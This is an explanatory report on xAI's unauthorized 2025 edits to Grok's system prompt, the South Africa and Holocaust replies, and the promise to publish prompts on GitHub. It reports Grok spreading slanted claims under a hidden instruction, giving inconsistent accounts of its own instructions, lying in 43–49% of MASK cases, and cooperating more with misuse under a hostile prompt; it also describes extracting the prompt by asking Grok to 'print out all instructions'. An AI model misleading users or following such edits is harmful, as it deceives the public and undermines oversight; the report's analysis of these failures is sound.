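# xAI's 2025 changes to Grok's system prompt and the publication of its prompts on GitHub

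## What is a system prompt, and how does a change to it reach users?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. People use it through its own app and website, and on the social network X, where an automated account, @grok (the "Grok bot"), replies to posts. In February and again in May 2025, xAI said that employees had changed Grok's instructions without approval. After the second incident, the company published the instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. It remained unclear who is responsible for such an edit and whether a public copy of the instructions lets outsiders catch the next one, and both questions depend on fairly ordinary engineering.

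### The text in front of the conversation

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company's servers put a text of their own before it, called the system prompt, which sets out how the chatbot should behave. *Make The Prompt Public*, by AI Futures Project, describes it as hidden text that comes before every consumer's exchange with the model and reminds the model of its role and values. The full input consists of the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, any web pages or posts the software has fetched, and the user's newest message, in that order. Developers train their models to give the system prompt more weight than anything a user writes.

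The model retains nothing between requests, so the servers send the system prompt with each one. An edit to the prompt therefore takes effect with the next answer for everyone whose request uses it, usually including people in the middle of a conversation.

Training, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. According to AI Futures Project, a company first writes down the values it wants, then researchers and AI systems turn that document into thousands of sample questions and answers, and training on these often takes weeks or months. The group argues that such a slow process doesn't suit an impulsive executive, and that this is why the most flagrant abuses have been carried out by changing the prompt.

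xAI could change Grok's prompt faster than its weights, as a repair in July 2025 showed. Users who asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion found that it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI announced that it had "tweaked the prompts", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*, but it described a fix to the underlying model as still "in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

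### Several prompts, with gaps to fill in

Grok has more than one system prompt. xAI describes its public GitHub repository, grok-prompts, as holding prompts for the chat assistant and for the Grok bot on X. (A repository is a folder of files with a recorded history of changes to them.) Editing the bot's prompt doesn't change the chat assistant's answers unless someone makes the same edit to the assistant's prompt.

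Businesses that build their own products on Grok reach the model through an API, a connection for programs instead of people. They can write their own system prompts, but xAI may still put text ahead of them. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a "fixed system prompt prefix" for API customers that restates the company's safety policy. OpenAI seems to do something similar. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, he got the right date in French, so text he had not written was evidently still in place.

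Grok 4.20, a newer version, can run as a team of cooperating agents, each with its own instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports no honesty test result for this mode because the test replaces the system prompt, which would have interfered with the agents' instructions.

The prompt files are also templates, with gaps and conditions that software resolves when a request arrives. The Grok 3 template that AI Futures Project quotes begins by identifying the model and its developer. Next comes a line about searching the web, which is included unless search is switched off for that request. A passage about remembering past conversations is included only if memory is on. The same file can therefore produce different prompts for two users, and someone who controls these settings could change the prompt the model receives without editing the file.

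Other material never passes through the template. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname in July 2025, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about itself, as xAI explained in a statement that Willison reproduced. The offending words were in the search results, so reading the prompt file would not have revealed them. AI Futures Project mentions that some people suspected something similar in the May 2025 incident, with the instruction coming in through a peripheral tool. If so, publishing the prompt would be irrelevant.

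### One sentence on its way to a reply

In its July fix, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt that began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and ruled out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison found the line in a commit on GitHub. The steps described next are how such a line usually reaches users at a software company, though xAI's process may differ in its details.

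An engineer types the sentence into the template in a working copy, then records the change as a commit. This entry in the repository's history holds the exact difference between the old and new text, an author's name, a date and a short message. Each commit also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, which makes it harder to rewrite the history unnoticed. The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the commit to the version that everyone shares. If the repository requires code review, a second person must read the difference and approve it before it can take effect. After approval, somebody merges the pull request, which adds the sentence to the shared version.

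The merged change affects users only after deployment, which copies the file to the servers that answer them, either all at once or to a small share of the servers first. The next request to reach an updated server gets the new template with its gaps filled in, so its reply is the first to be affected.

Editing and committing a change are normally done alone and do no harm by themselves, but one person could also bypass review when merging the change. Unless the repository is configured to require code review, any employee with write access to the shared version can push a commit directly to it or merge their own pull request. Even when review is required, administrators can often override the rule.

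Deployment is probably the more serious gap. Some companies keep prompts in a settings store outside the code so that staff can correct a product's behavior within minutes. Anyone with access to the store can then replace the live prompt without a pull request or even a commit. Strict review of the repository doesn't prevent this unless the servers accept prompts only from the repository.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had changed the prompt without checking with any colleague, believing it "would help". The post is no longer on X, but Willison preserved the remark. It shows that one person could change the prompt alone, but not whether that person bypassed review at the merge or at deployment, or whether there was any review to bypass.

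Publishing a prompt change on GitHub is a separate step from putting it into use. In July 2025 Willison described xAI's updates to the public repository as a manual process and urged the company to automate them. The prompt that outsiders can read is therefore a separate copy from the one the servers send to the model, and somebody has to copy each change across. An employee who secretly adds a sentence to the running prompt has no reason to add it to the public copy.

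### Why a prompt counts as a safety setting

xAI uses system prompts as a safety measure. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 30 (xAI, 2025) describes how the company manages severe risks from its models, and xAI states that the document complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The framework lists system prompts among the safeguards against malicious use, along with safety training and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. The prompts give "high-priority instructions" that enforce xAI's basic refusal policy, under which Grok should decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. In the section on loss of control, xAI says it also uses the system prompt to instruct its models directly not to deceive or deliberately mislead the user.

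xAI had already measured some of the effect of system prompt instructions. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included the refusal policy, and that adding a warning about jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) defeated many common ones. Explicit instructions in the prompt were the "primary safeguard" against deception and political bias. xAI says bias is a particular concern for Grok because it answers on X, where slanted answers could alter public discourse. The card gives no scores for the model without these instructions, so readers cannot tell how much worse it would perform if someone deleted them.

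By November 2025, xAI had moved part of this work into training. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training the model to be honest, whereas xAI had relied on instructing Grok 4 to be honest. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases and the two versions of Grok 4.1 lied in 49% and 46%, so the results do not show that training worked better. The December framework requires a rate below 50% for release.

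xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt in place. The scores thus describe a model and a prompt together, and anyone who edits the prompt afterwards creates a combination that nobody has tested. With a margin of one percentage point, that is more than a technicality. xAI (2026), in the successor framework that took effect on June 30, names several occasions that may call for a fresh evaluation, such as an updated model or a serious incident. An edited prompt is not among them by name.

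A model that follows its system prompt closely will also follow a harmful one. xAI found this in an automated audit of Grok 4.20, in which another AI system built detailed scenarios to draw out misbehavior. In scenarios where the model acted as an agent, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 18% of the time. When the auditors replaced the system prompt with one that encouraged misuse, the rate rose to 32%. Grok 4's rate was 16% in both conditions. xAI calls the new weakness a side effect of better instruction-following, which also makes a system prompt useful as a safeguard.

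Refusal training limits what a hostile prompt can do. On xAI's set of single, plainly harmful requests, Grok 4.20 almost never complied, even when the attack was in the system message. But this kind of training is unlikely to stop an instruction to slant an answer on a political question, which is less blatantly harmful.

The 2026 framework still lists system prompts as a safeguard against misuse, though the sentence about instructing models not to deceive has gone. The practice itself seems to have survived. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the company writes that system prompts steer the model toward honesty and truth-seeking. (SpaceXAI is a trading name of xAI, as a note in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) explains.)

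### Preventing, detecting and attributing a change

If a prompt is a safety setting, protecting it involves three separate jobs: trying to prevent bad changes from reaching users, trying to detect any that do, and trying to prove afterwards who made them. A company can do one of these well and still fail at the others.

Preventing unauthorized prompt changes depends on enforcing code review and limiting who can edit the live settings. xAI's December framework mentions role-based access controls and real-time monitoring, but as protection against theft of its models rather than against an employee altering a prompt. The 2026 version comes closer to addressing that risk because it lists insiders among the threats and commits xAI to "least-privilege" access, which gives employees only the permissions their work requires.

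An engineer, or an outsider with an accurate public copy, may spot a strange sentence in the prompt. Otherwise somebody has to notice strange answers, and xAI lists public comments on X among the signals it watches. Watching for strange answers works well for catching a crude edit that makes Grok bring up the same subject in unrelated conversations, but poorly for catching a model that steers people toward its owner's opinions in ways that look natural, which worries AI Futures Project more.

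The name and date on a commit don't prove who made a change or when, because the author's software supplies both. When Willison wanted to browse the history of the prompts that Anthropic, a rival developer, publishes for its chatbot Claude, he had an AI tool arrange them as a series of commits with what he called "fake git commit dates". He did this openly and for a harmless purpose, but a dishonest author could use the same method. Records that the author doesn't control are better evidence, such as the server's log of which account sent the commit, who approved it and who deployed it. Those records normally stay inside the company. Even a complete log identifies only the account, not which person or AI system was using it. SpaceXAI reports that an early version of Grok 4.6, assigned to speed up its own chat service, opened seven pull requests in five hours, and that three of those changes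 now handle live Grok traffic. The changes concerned speed and did not alter the prompts.

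## What was changed in February and May 2025, and how did xAI explain it?

An unauthorized edit in February 2025 added an instruction for the Grok 3 chat assistant to disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May edit, the Grok bot on X answered questions about baseball and pet photos with remarks about white farmers in South Africa for several hours on a Wednesday. xAI explained the May edit more formally than the February one, but in some respects disclosed less.

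### February: an instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025. Musk had advertised it as "maximally truth-seeking", and within days users were posting answers that he is unlikely to have enjoyed. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the model put Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and in other conversations it called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, described the death penalty answer as a "really terrible and bad failure". The company dealt with it by adding a line to the prompt, and said a permanent fix would follow once it had found the cause. Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources Saying He Spread Misinformation*, got Grok to print the new line, which told the model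 to answer that an AI is not allowed to make that choice.

xAI was therefore already editing the prompt that week as a quick fix for embarrassing answers. The unauthorized edit used the same fix for the answers about misinformation.

On February 23, an X user who posts about AI and law under the name Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of Grok 3's instructions. VentureBeat reported that one of them read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users could get Grok to reveal it just by asking. *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”* (Jackson, 2025) describes how a user asked Grok who was the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and told it to "print out all instructions" it followed in finding sources for the answer. Grok returned a list of rules, many of which the user had not supplied. The line also appeared in Grok's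 chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, which users could choose to see, according to a Business Insider report that Reason (2025) quotes.

Someone who asked Grok about cooking or tax law would probably have seen nothing odd, because the instruction only affected which sources the model used on a single subject. Even on that subject it worked poorly. Business Insider found that Grok still named Musk as a "notable contender" for biggest spreader while the instruction was in place. Walls also got Grok to write a profane address to both men, telling them that they shared some wild material on X. So much of the criticism may have survived because an instruction to ignore certain search results doesn't change what the model learned in training.

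Nobody outside xAI knows when the line was added. Grok 3 was only about six days old, so the line can't have been there longer than that, and it may have been there for much less time. On February 22 The Decoder was still describing answers that named Musk, though Grok's answers varied with the wording of the question, and some of the examples may have been a few days old.

This incident happened in February 2025, though some later reports wrongly give the year as 2024. Grok 3 did not exist in February 2024, and the post by Walls that MacRumors (2025) reproduced is dated February 23, 2025.

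### Babuschkin's explanation

xAI issued no formal statement in February that the press reported. The explanation came from Babuschkin, in a string of replies to users on X, and the parts don't fit together perfectly.

Babuschkin first confirmed that the instruction was real. He wrote on the Sunday that an employee had "pushed the change without asking" and that xAI had since reverted it because it was "obviously not in line with our values". He gave a longer answer to a user who mocked Musk for calling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a swindler while shielding himself from the same charge. Windows Central's *Elon was not involved at any point* (2025) prints that answer in full. Babuschkin told the user that they were "over-indexing" on one employee's well-meant edit, or reading too much into it. He said that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it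 was asking Grok to do, that it had reverted the line immediately after people pointed it out, and that Musk had played no part. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he added, and he said he was glad that xAI was keeping the prompts open.

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that other replies described the employee as someone who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Jackson, Babuschkin also said the employee had seen the negative posts on X and thought the line would help. "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes," Babuschkin wrote.

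People still criticized xAI after that remark about the team. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused xAI's management of blaming an employee to protect itself. Others pointed out that Babuschkin had once worked at OpenAI himself, as MacRumors noted. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?"

Babuschkin's answers on this point seem to conflict. In one post he wrote that the employee acted without asking anyone for confirmation, which suggests the employee worked alone. In another, reported by both Jackson and The Decoder, he wrote that code reviewers missed the line before a larger update went live. Both could be true if the employee added one sentence to a large batch of changes and the reviewers approved the batch without reading it closely, but he doesn't say in his posts whether this happened.

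Babuschkin's claim that the system was working has some support. Users found the line and publicized it, and xAI removed it the same day. The company could have denied that the line existed, and a screenshot alone would have been weak evidence against it. But the openness he praised was limited. xAI had not published its prompts, only left them easy to extract, so users could get the text by asking the chatbot. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt also told Grok never to display its instructions. Babuschkin said this was meant to stop the model from adding them to answers where nobody wanted them. That is plausible, since the instruction did not stop users who asked, though an instruction with that purpose could have allowed disclosure on request.

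After the reversal, Al-Sibai asked Grok a similar question. Grok described Musk as "frequently identified as one of the most significant spreaders of disinformation" on X, and the instructions it printed no longer included the order to ignore sources. Nolan also asked, and Grok answered that Musk amplified disinformation but was "not the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme".

This frankness did not last. By April 13, The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name a biggest spreader of misinformation, and that rephrasing the question made no difference. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected another means of control, such as further training of the model. When somebody asked for more openness about such means, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The Decoder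 thought the shift was intentional because it was so consistent, but it might have been a side effect of an ordinary model update. Either way, Grok had become more guarded about Musk and Trump through a change that users could not inspect, two months after a cruder attempt had failed in public.

### May 14: South Africa in every other reply

The second incident concerned the false claim that white people in South Africa, particularly farmers, are victims of a genocide. Police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most are motivated by theft (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). Supporters of the claim often cite the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer", whose title uses a word for a white farmer, as incitement. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has repeatedly promoted the claim.

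On Monday, May 12, the Trump administration received a first group of white South Africans as refugees. The next day Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, each supposedly standing for a murdered white farmer, and X users asked the Grok bot whether this was true. Grok replied that the crosses commemorated farm attack victims of all races. In March it had also contradicted one of Musk's posts on the subject.

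By Wednesday afternoon users had noticed that Grok was bringing up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) reported that Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at *The New York Times*, drew wide attention to the pattern and collected examples, including questions about Manchester United players, American football and a person's selfies. In one case that Nolan and Smith describe, a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok gave the number and then abruptly turned to farm attacks. Another user asked for an explanation of a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game *Fortnite*. Grok advised building a base with one's squad, then discussed whether "Kill the Boer" incites violence.

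Several people reproduced the behavior themselves, which mattered because screenshots can be faked. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* describes a test in which staff found an old post with a photograph of a puppy, asked Grok "is this true?" and received a paragraph on farm murders. CNBC got similar results from several accounts, and Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same result with a picture she had taken at a dog show. Grok did not always respond this way. When Gizmodo's staff asked the same question under a famous joke post about a man who spends $3,600 on candles, Grok explained the joke. A question about an article in *Time* also got a normal answer.

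Outsiders identified the probable cause before xAI said anything. Golbeck told Cheddar that chatbot answers usually vary a good deal, but these kept making nearly identical points whatever the user had asked. She concluded that somebody had "hard-coded" a response and made a mistake that caused it to come up far more often than intended. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media suspected the system prompt, since editing it is how someone would change a bot's output very quickly without much regard for side effects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts this with a slower method that Anthropic had used a year earlier to make a version of its chatbot obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers first had to locate the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them.

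Grok itself gave two versions of the instruction. Thompson (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* that Grok, asked in a thread whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation, gave an equivocal answer and then wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what purported to be the text of the edit. According to The Decoder, that text also told the model to be broadly skeptical of mainstream narratives. xAI did not confirm either version, and a chatbot's report of its own instructions may be made up.

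Grok's inconsistent answers that week are a particular reason for caution. NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (2025) reports that on Wednesday Grok told CNBC it appeared to have received an instruction, but cited X posts and news articles about its own odd replies as evidence. By Thursday morning, it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to endorse such ideas. In a reply that Nolan and Smith published the same morning, it attributed its replies to an instruction from "my creators at xAI".

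If the instruction did order Grok to accept the genocide claim, Grok followed it only partly. Most of the published replies present the claim as disputed, mention that courts reject it, and conclude that the truth is unclear. The reply to the puppy post ended with "I'm skeptical of both sides". One might expect this from a model whose training and other instructions favor evidence when a new instruction tells it to do the opposite. The replies still misled readers by treating a debunked claim as an open question. Far fewer people would have noticed if Grok had done this only when asked about South Africa.

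The odd replies stopped within hours. Toler wrote that X had "fixed it", and by 6:45 p.m. Eastern time Gizmodo had found that its own reply was gone, along with many others. News outlets then had to rely on their screenshots. Deleting the replies spared later readers some misinformation, but it removed much of the evidence from public view before xAI had explained anything.

### xAI's statement and its three promises

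xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Altman used the silence to predict on X that a "full and transparent explanation" would surely come soon, before breaking into a parody of Grok's replies. The explanation came on the evening of Thursday, May 15, in a post from xAI's own account on X. It was the company's first public comment on the matter, according to CNBC Africa. Some copies of the post show the date as May 16, presumably because of time zones.

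xAI wrote that "an unauthorized modification" had changed the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X at "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on May 14. It said the edit told Grok to give a particular answer on "a political topic", which broke the company's own rules and values. xAI also said it had investigated thoroughly.

xAI gave the time as 3:15 AM PST, but in May California is on daylight time, an hour ahead of Pacific Standard Time, so 3:15 AM PST would literally be 4:15 AM there. xAI more likely meant 3:15 AM local time. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reads it that way, giving 6:15 a.m. Eastern as the equivalent.

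On that reading, about twelve and a half hours passed between the edit and Gizmodo's note that X had deleted its reply. Yet 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), like most of the coverage, refers to "a few hours". The replies may have begun in the morning and gone unnoticed until the afternoon, or the edit may not have reached all of X's users at once. The length of the incident remains uncertain because it is unclear when users received the first altered answer, and xAI did not say when it made the repair.

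In May, xAI also did not name South Africa, quote the edit or identify the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not mention any consequences for that person either. Gizmodo pointed out that the company had not said an employee made the change. The familiar phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, in a joking reply that VentureBeat quotes. When a writer for *Rolling Stone* asked whether the employee was Musk, Grok called it a "juicy theory" but expressed doubt, and its reply is not evidence either way. In February, by contrast, Babuschkin had confirmed the wording of the edit and described the employee's background and motive within about a day.

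The statement ended with three promises.

The first was to publish the prompts. "Starting now, we are publishing our Grok system prompts openly on GitHub," xAI wrote. The public would be able to review them and "give feedback to every prompt change that we ...". The commitment covers every change to Grok's prompts in general, although the incident involved only the bot on X. But xAI did not say whether it would publish changes before, when or after they took effect. The timing matters because feedback is less useful once a change already reaches millions of people.

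xAI's second promise was to add "additional checks and measures" so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It said that in May its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", whereas in Babuschkin's account of February, reviewers had the chance to catch the line but missed it. xAI did not describe the weakness in the process or the new checks, so readers could not judge whether the checks addressed the weakness.

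The third was a "24/7 monitoring team" to respond to incidents with Grok's answers that automated systems had not caught. xAI said the team would help it react faster "if all other measures fail". The wording implies that some automated monitoring already existed. If so, it had either missed Grok bringing up farm murders in replies to pictures of dogs or raised an alarm that nobody acted on for hours.

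Platformer called the publication of prompts a welcome step "if the company sticks with it" and described the monitoring team as a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety. It also noted that xAI had just missed its own deadline for publishing a final AI safety framework. xAI's three promises did not include telling the public who had made an unauthorized change.

### The replies about the Holocaust

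On the day xAI published its statement, Grok gave another answer that caused alarm. When a user asked how many Jews the Nazis had murdered, Grok gave the accepted figure of about six million and attributed it to mainstream sources, but added that it was "sceptical of these figures without primary evidence" (Kassam, 2025, *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism*). It suggested that someone might have manipulated the numbers for political ends. There is abundant primary evidence, including the Nazis' own records. Grok also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned genocide, but The Independent (2025) noted that the US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as Holocaust denial.

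When users asked for an explanation the next day, Grok blamed the South Africa edit. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok attributed its skepticism to "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14, 2025" and said this was corrected by May 15. Elsewhere, Grok cited a "programming error" and claimed that xAI had blamed a rogue employee. It also said that academics still debated the exact figures, which critics thought likely to confuse people further. Futurism (2025) found another reply in which Grok defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

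Several headlines presented these replies as xAI's explanation, although the articles themselves attributed them to Grok. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that xAI had yet to clarify the matter, and The Decoder wrote on May 19 that the company had not said whether the answer was connected with the edit. Grok's explanation is weak evidence for such a connection, because by Friday anyone searching X could find xAI's post about an unauthorized change on May 14, and the model may have drawn on that post.

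The Holocaust reply could still be connected to the South Africa replies. The Decoder suggested that an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, if the text Tufekci obtained was genuine, could have unintentionally affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust as well as South Africa. The timing makes this a little less plausible, because the South Africa replies had apparently stopped by Wednesday evening and the Holocaust reply dates from Thursday. Either the fix was still incomplete, or Grok's distrust of mainstream sources came from something else, perhaps parts of the prompt that xAI had approved. When The Decoder tested Grok again on May 21, Grok answered questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

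### The two incidents compared

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt affected | Grok 3 chat assistant | Grok bot on X |
| Text of the change | Known. Users extracted the line and Babuschkin confirmed it | Unknown. xAI described it only in general terms, and the circulating versions come from Grok's own replies |
| Who noticed | X users who asked Grok for its instructions, among them Wyatt Walls | Aric Toler and other X users, from the off-topic replies. Gizmodo, CNBC and Jen Golbeck reproduced them |
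| How long it ran | Start unknown, six days at most. xAI reverted it on February 23 | From about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14. The replies stopped later that day, but xAI gave no time for the repair |
| Who explained it | Babuschkin, in replies to users on X | xAI, in a statement on the evening of May 15 |
| Who got the blame | An unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI | Nobody in particular. xAI spoke of an "unauthorized modification" |
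| Account of the review | Reviewers missed the line | Somebody circumvented the review |
| What xAI promised | No new safeguard in the posts that the press reported | Prompts on GitHub, additional checks on prompt changes and a 24/7 monitoring team |

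## Do xAI's explanations show who was responsible, and would its promised checks prevent a repeat?

xAI's explanations don't settle who was responsible. In February the company described a person but gave conflicting accounts of the process, and in May it described a failure of process but no person. Software engineers have a standard form for this kind of explanation, the postmortem, which they write after an outage to establish what went wrong and how to avoid a repeat. For a bad prompt edit, a full postmortem would give the exact text that changed, who wrote it, who approved it, how it got past review, how long the company took to notice, and what the company did afterwards.

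### A fuller account from OpenAI

Twelve days before the South Africa edit, OpenAI published an account of this kind, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025) had called OpenAI's short first explanation "relatively thin", but this second one reminded him of "a good outage postmortem".

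OpenAI explained that it had combined several adjustments that each looked useful alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also described how the update got through review. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

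OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behavior. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch and to add tests for sycophancy. It had also said too little about this update, and promised to announce even subtle ones.

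OpenAI named no individuals. What happened there was also easier to explain, because nobody had broken a rule. Privacy and a possible legal dispute are good reasons for a company to say less when it suspects an employee of misconduct, but they mainly justify withholding the person's identity. They don't explain why xAI withheld the wording of the May edit, the time of the repair and the weakness in its review process. Describing the weakness might have helped someone exploit it, but only until xAI fixed it.

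| Item | xAI, February 2025 | xAI, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Yes, after users had extracted the line | No, only that it concerned "a political topic" | Mostly. It described the main changes to training, without figures |
| Author | In part: an employee who had come from OpenAI | No | No individual |
| Approver | No. Babuschkin mentioned reviewers but did not identify them | No | The company, without naming anyone |
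| How it got past review | Two accounts that seem to conflict | Only that somebody circumvented the review | Yes |
| Time to detection | No | No, only when the edit was made | Yes, about two days after full release |
| Corrective steps | Removal of the line | Three promises, with no details of the new checks | Yes, with times for the repair |

Other people added details that xAI's May account had left out, sometimes wrongly. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sixteen members of Congress wrote that xAI had blamed Grok's Holocaust reply on the unauthorized modification. They cited xAI's May statement, which did not mention the Holocaust. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also says xAI blamed the modification for the reply. It reports that xAI blamed an employee for the edit too, though the company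 had only implied this.

### Who might have been behind the edits

The simplest possibility is that one employee acted alone each time. This fits the February edit fairly well, since Babuschkin gave an innocent motive and said Musk was not involved, and quick fixes to the prompt seem to have been normal at xAI that week. In May, xAI gave no motive and did not deny that Musk was involved. The May edit was clumsy enough to be the work of one person in a hurry, but a hurried order from above could have produced the same result.

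Many people suspected that Musk wanted the May edit, given his history of promoting the genocide claim. Grok had also contradicted him on the subject the day before. Platformer pointed out that he shared several more posts promoting the claim afterward. AI Futures Project reported a more general suspicion about why xAI had so many incidents with rogue employees. All of this is evidence that Musk had a motive, but it doesn't show that he ordered the edit.

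xAI's management did steer Grok's politics by other means. Internal documents that Business Insider reviewed, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, advised the workers who label training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". Managers who do this might be willing to slant a prompt too, though they would have less need to do it secretly at night.

The approved prompt was also closer to the reported edit than xAI's statement suggests. Newsday found the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" among the instructions that xAI put on GitHub the day after the incident. The unconfirmed text that Tufekci got from Grok included a similar instruction to be skeptical. An employee could have made such an edit without being ordered to, seeing it as applying company policy to a subject that the owner cared about.

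A more mundane possibility is that xAI's process was too loose for "unauthorized" to mean much. If engineers routinely changed the live prompt by themselves, the company may have invoked its rule only when a change embarrassed it. Babuschkin's remark that reviewers missed the February line gives this some support, since a change that reviewers let through is hard to call "unauthorized". In May someone got around the review, so xAI's software evidently did not enforce the rule everywhere.

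These explanations can overlap. An employee might have acted alone, under a weak process, hoping to please Musk. I don't think the public evidence rules this out for either edit, and it doesn't clearly favor any explanation for the May edit.

xAI's internal records could narrow things down. The server logs would identify an account, and messages from the preceding hours might contain a request from a manager, unless the manager made it in person. The history of other prompt changes would be just as useful. If nearly all of them had a second person's approval, the May edit was a real exception, but if many had none, the process was the larger problem. The members of Congress asked about this directly: did xAI follow a different process on May 14 from its usual one? They wanted an answer by August 11, 2025. It is unclear whether they got one.

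### What has come out since

As of December 2026, no one has publicly identified who made any of the edits, and xAI has released none of these records. The closest thing to inside testimony comes from Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Kim worked at xAI from 2024 until September 2025, including during both incidents.

Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026, claiming they had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says Musk expected xAI to test safety properly, but that Kim's own supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those instructions. He says Ba fired him just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety*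 (2026) adds that Kim had told his supervisors that Grok "tended to discriminate against certain racial groups".

Kim repeated some of these claims before the New York City Council on October 16. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), he testified that his boss had called work on AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway, and claimed that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. A SpaceX manager told the council that she did not know about Kim's dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed the manager was lying under oath.

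None of Kim's reported allegations concerns the prompt edits. If his account is true, a loose process becomes more likely and an order from Musk slightly less likely, because Kim says Musk asked for safeguards and a subordinate ignored them. But Kim is seeking damages, and no court has yet tested his allegations. Musk's position on safety testing is also weak evidence of what he wanted Grok to tell people about South Africa. The lawsuit might still produce documents on how xAI reviewed changes to Grok.

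Many of the people who could explain the process may no longer work at xAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter about staff departures from SOC Investment Group, an investor organization. In March 2026, after those departures, Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Former employees may feel freer to talk, but a safeguard that xAI set up in May 2025 may no longer be in place.

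WIRED reported on another letter, addressed to SpaceX's investors, which lists Grok's "white genocide" replies as one of the xAI incidents deserving more scrutiny.

### Would the promised checks have stopped the edits?

xAI promised that employees would be unable to change the prompt "without review". The obvious way to do this is to have GitHub or similar software block any merge that a second person has not approved. A company can also choose who must approve changes to particular files, and can cancel an approval if the author adds anything afterwards. Without that last setting, an engineer could get approval for a harmless edit and then slip in another sentence before merging.

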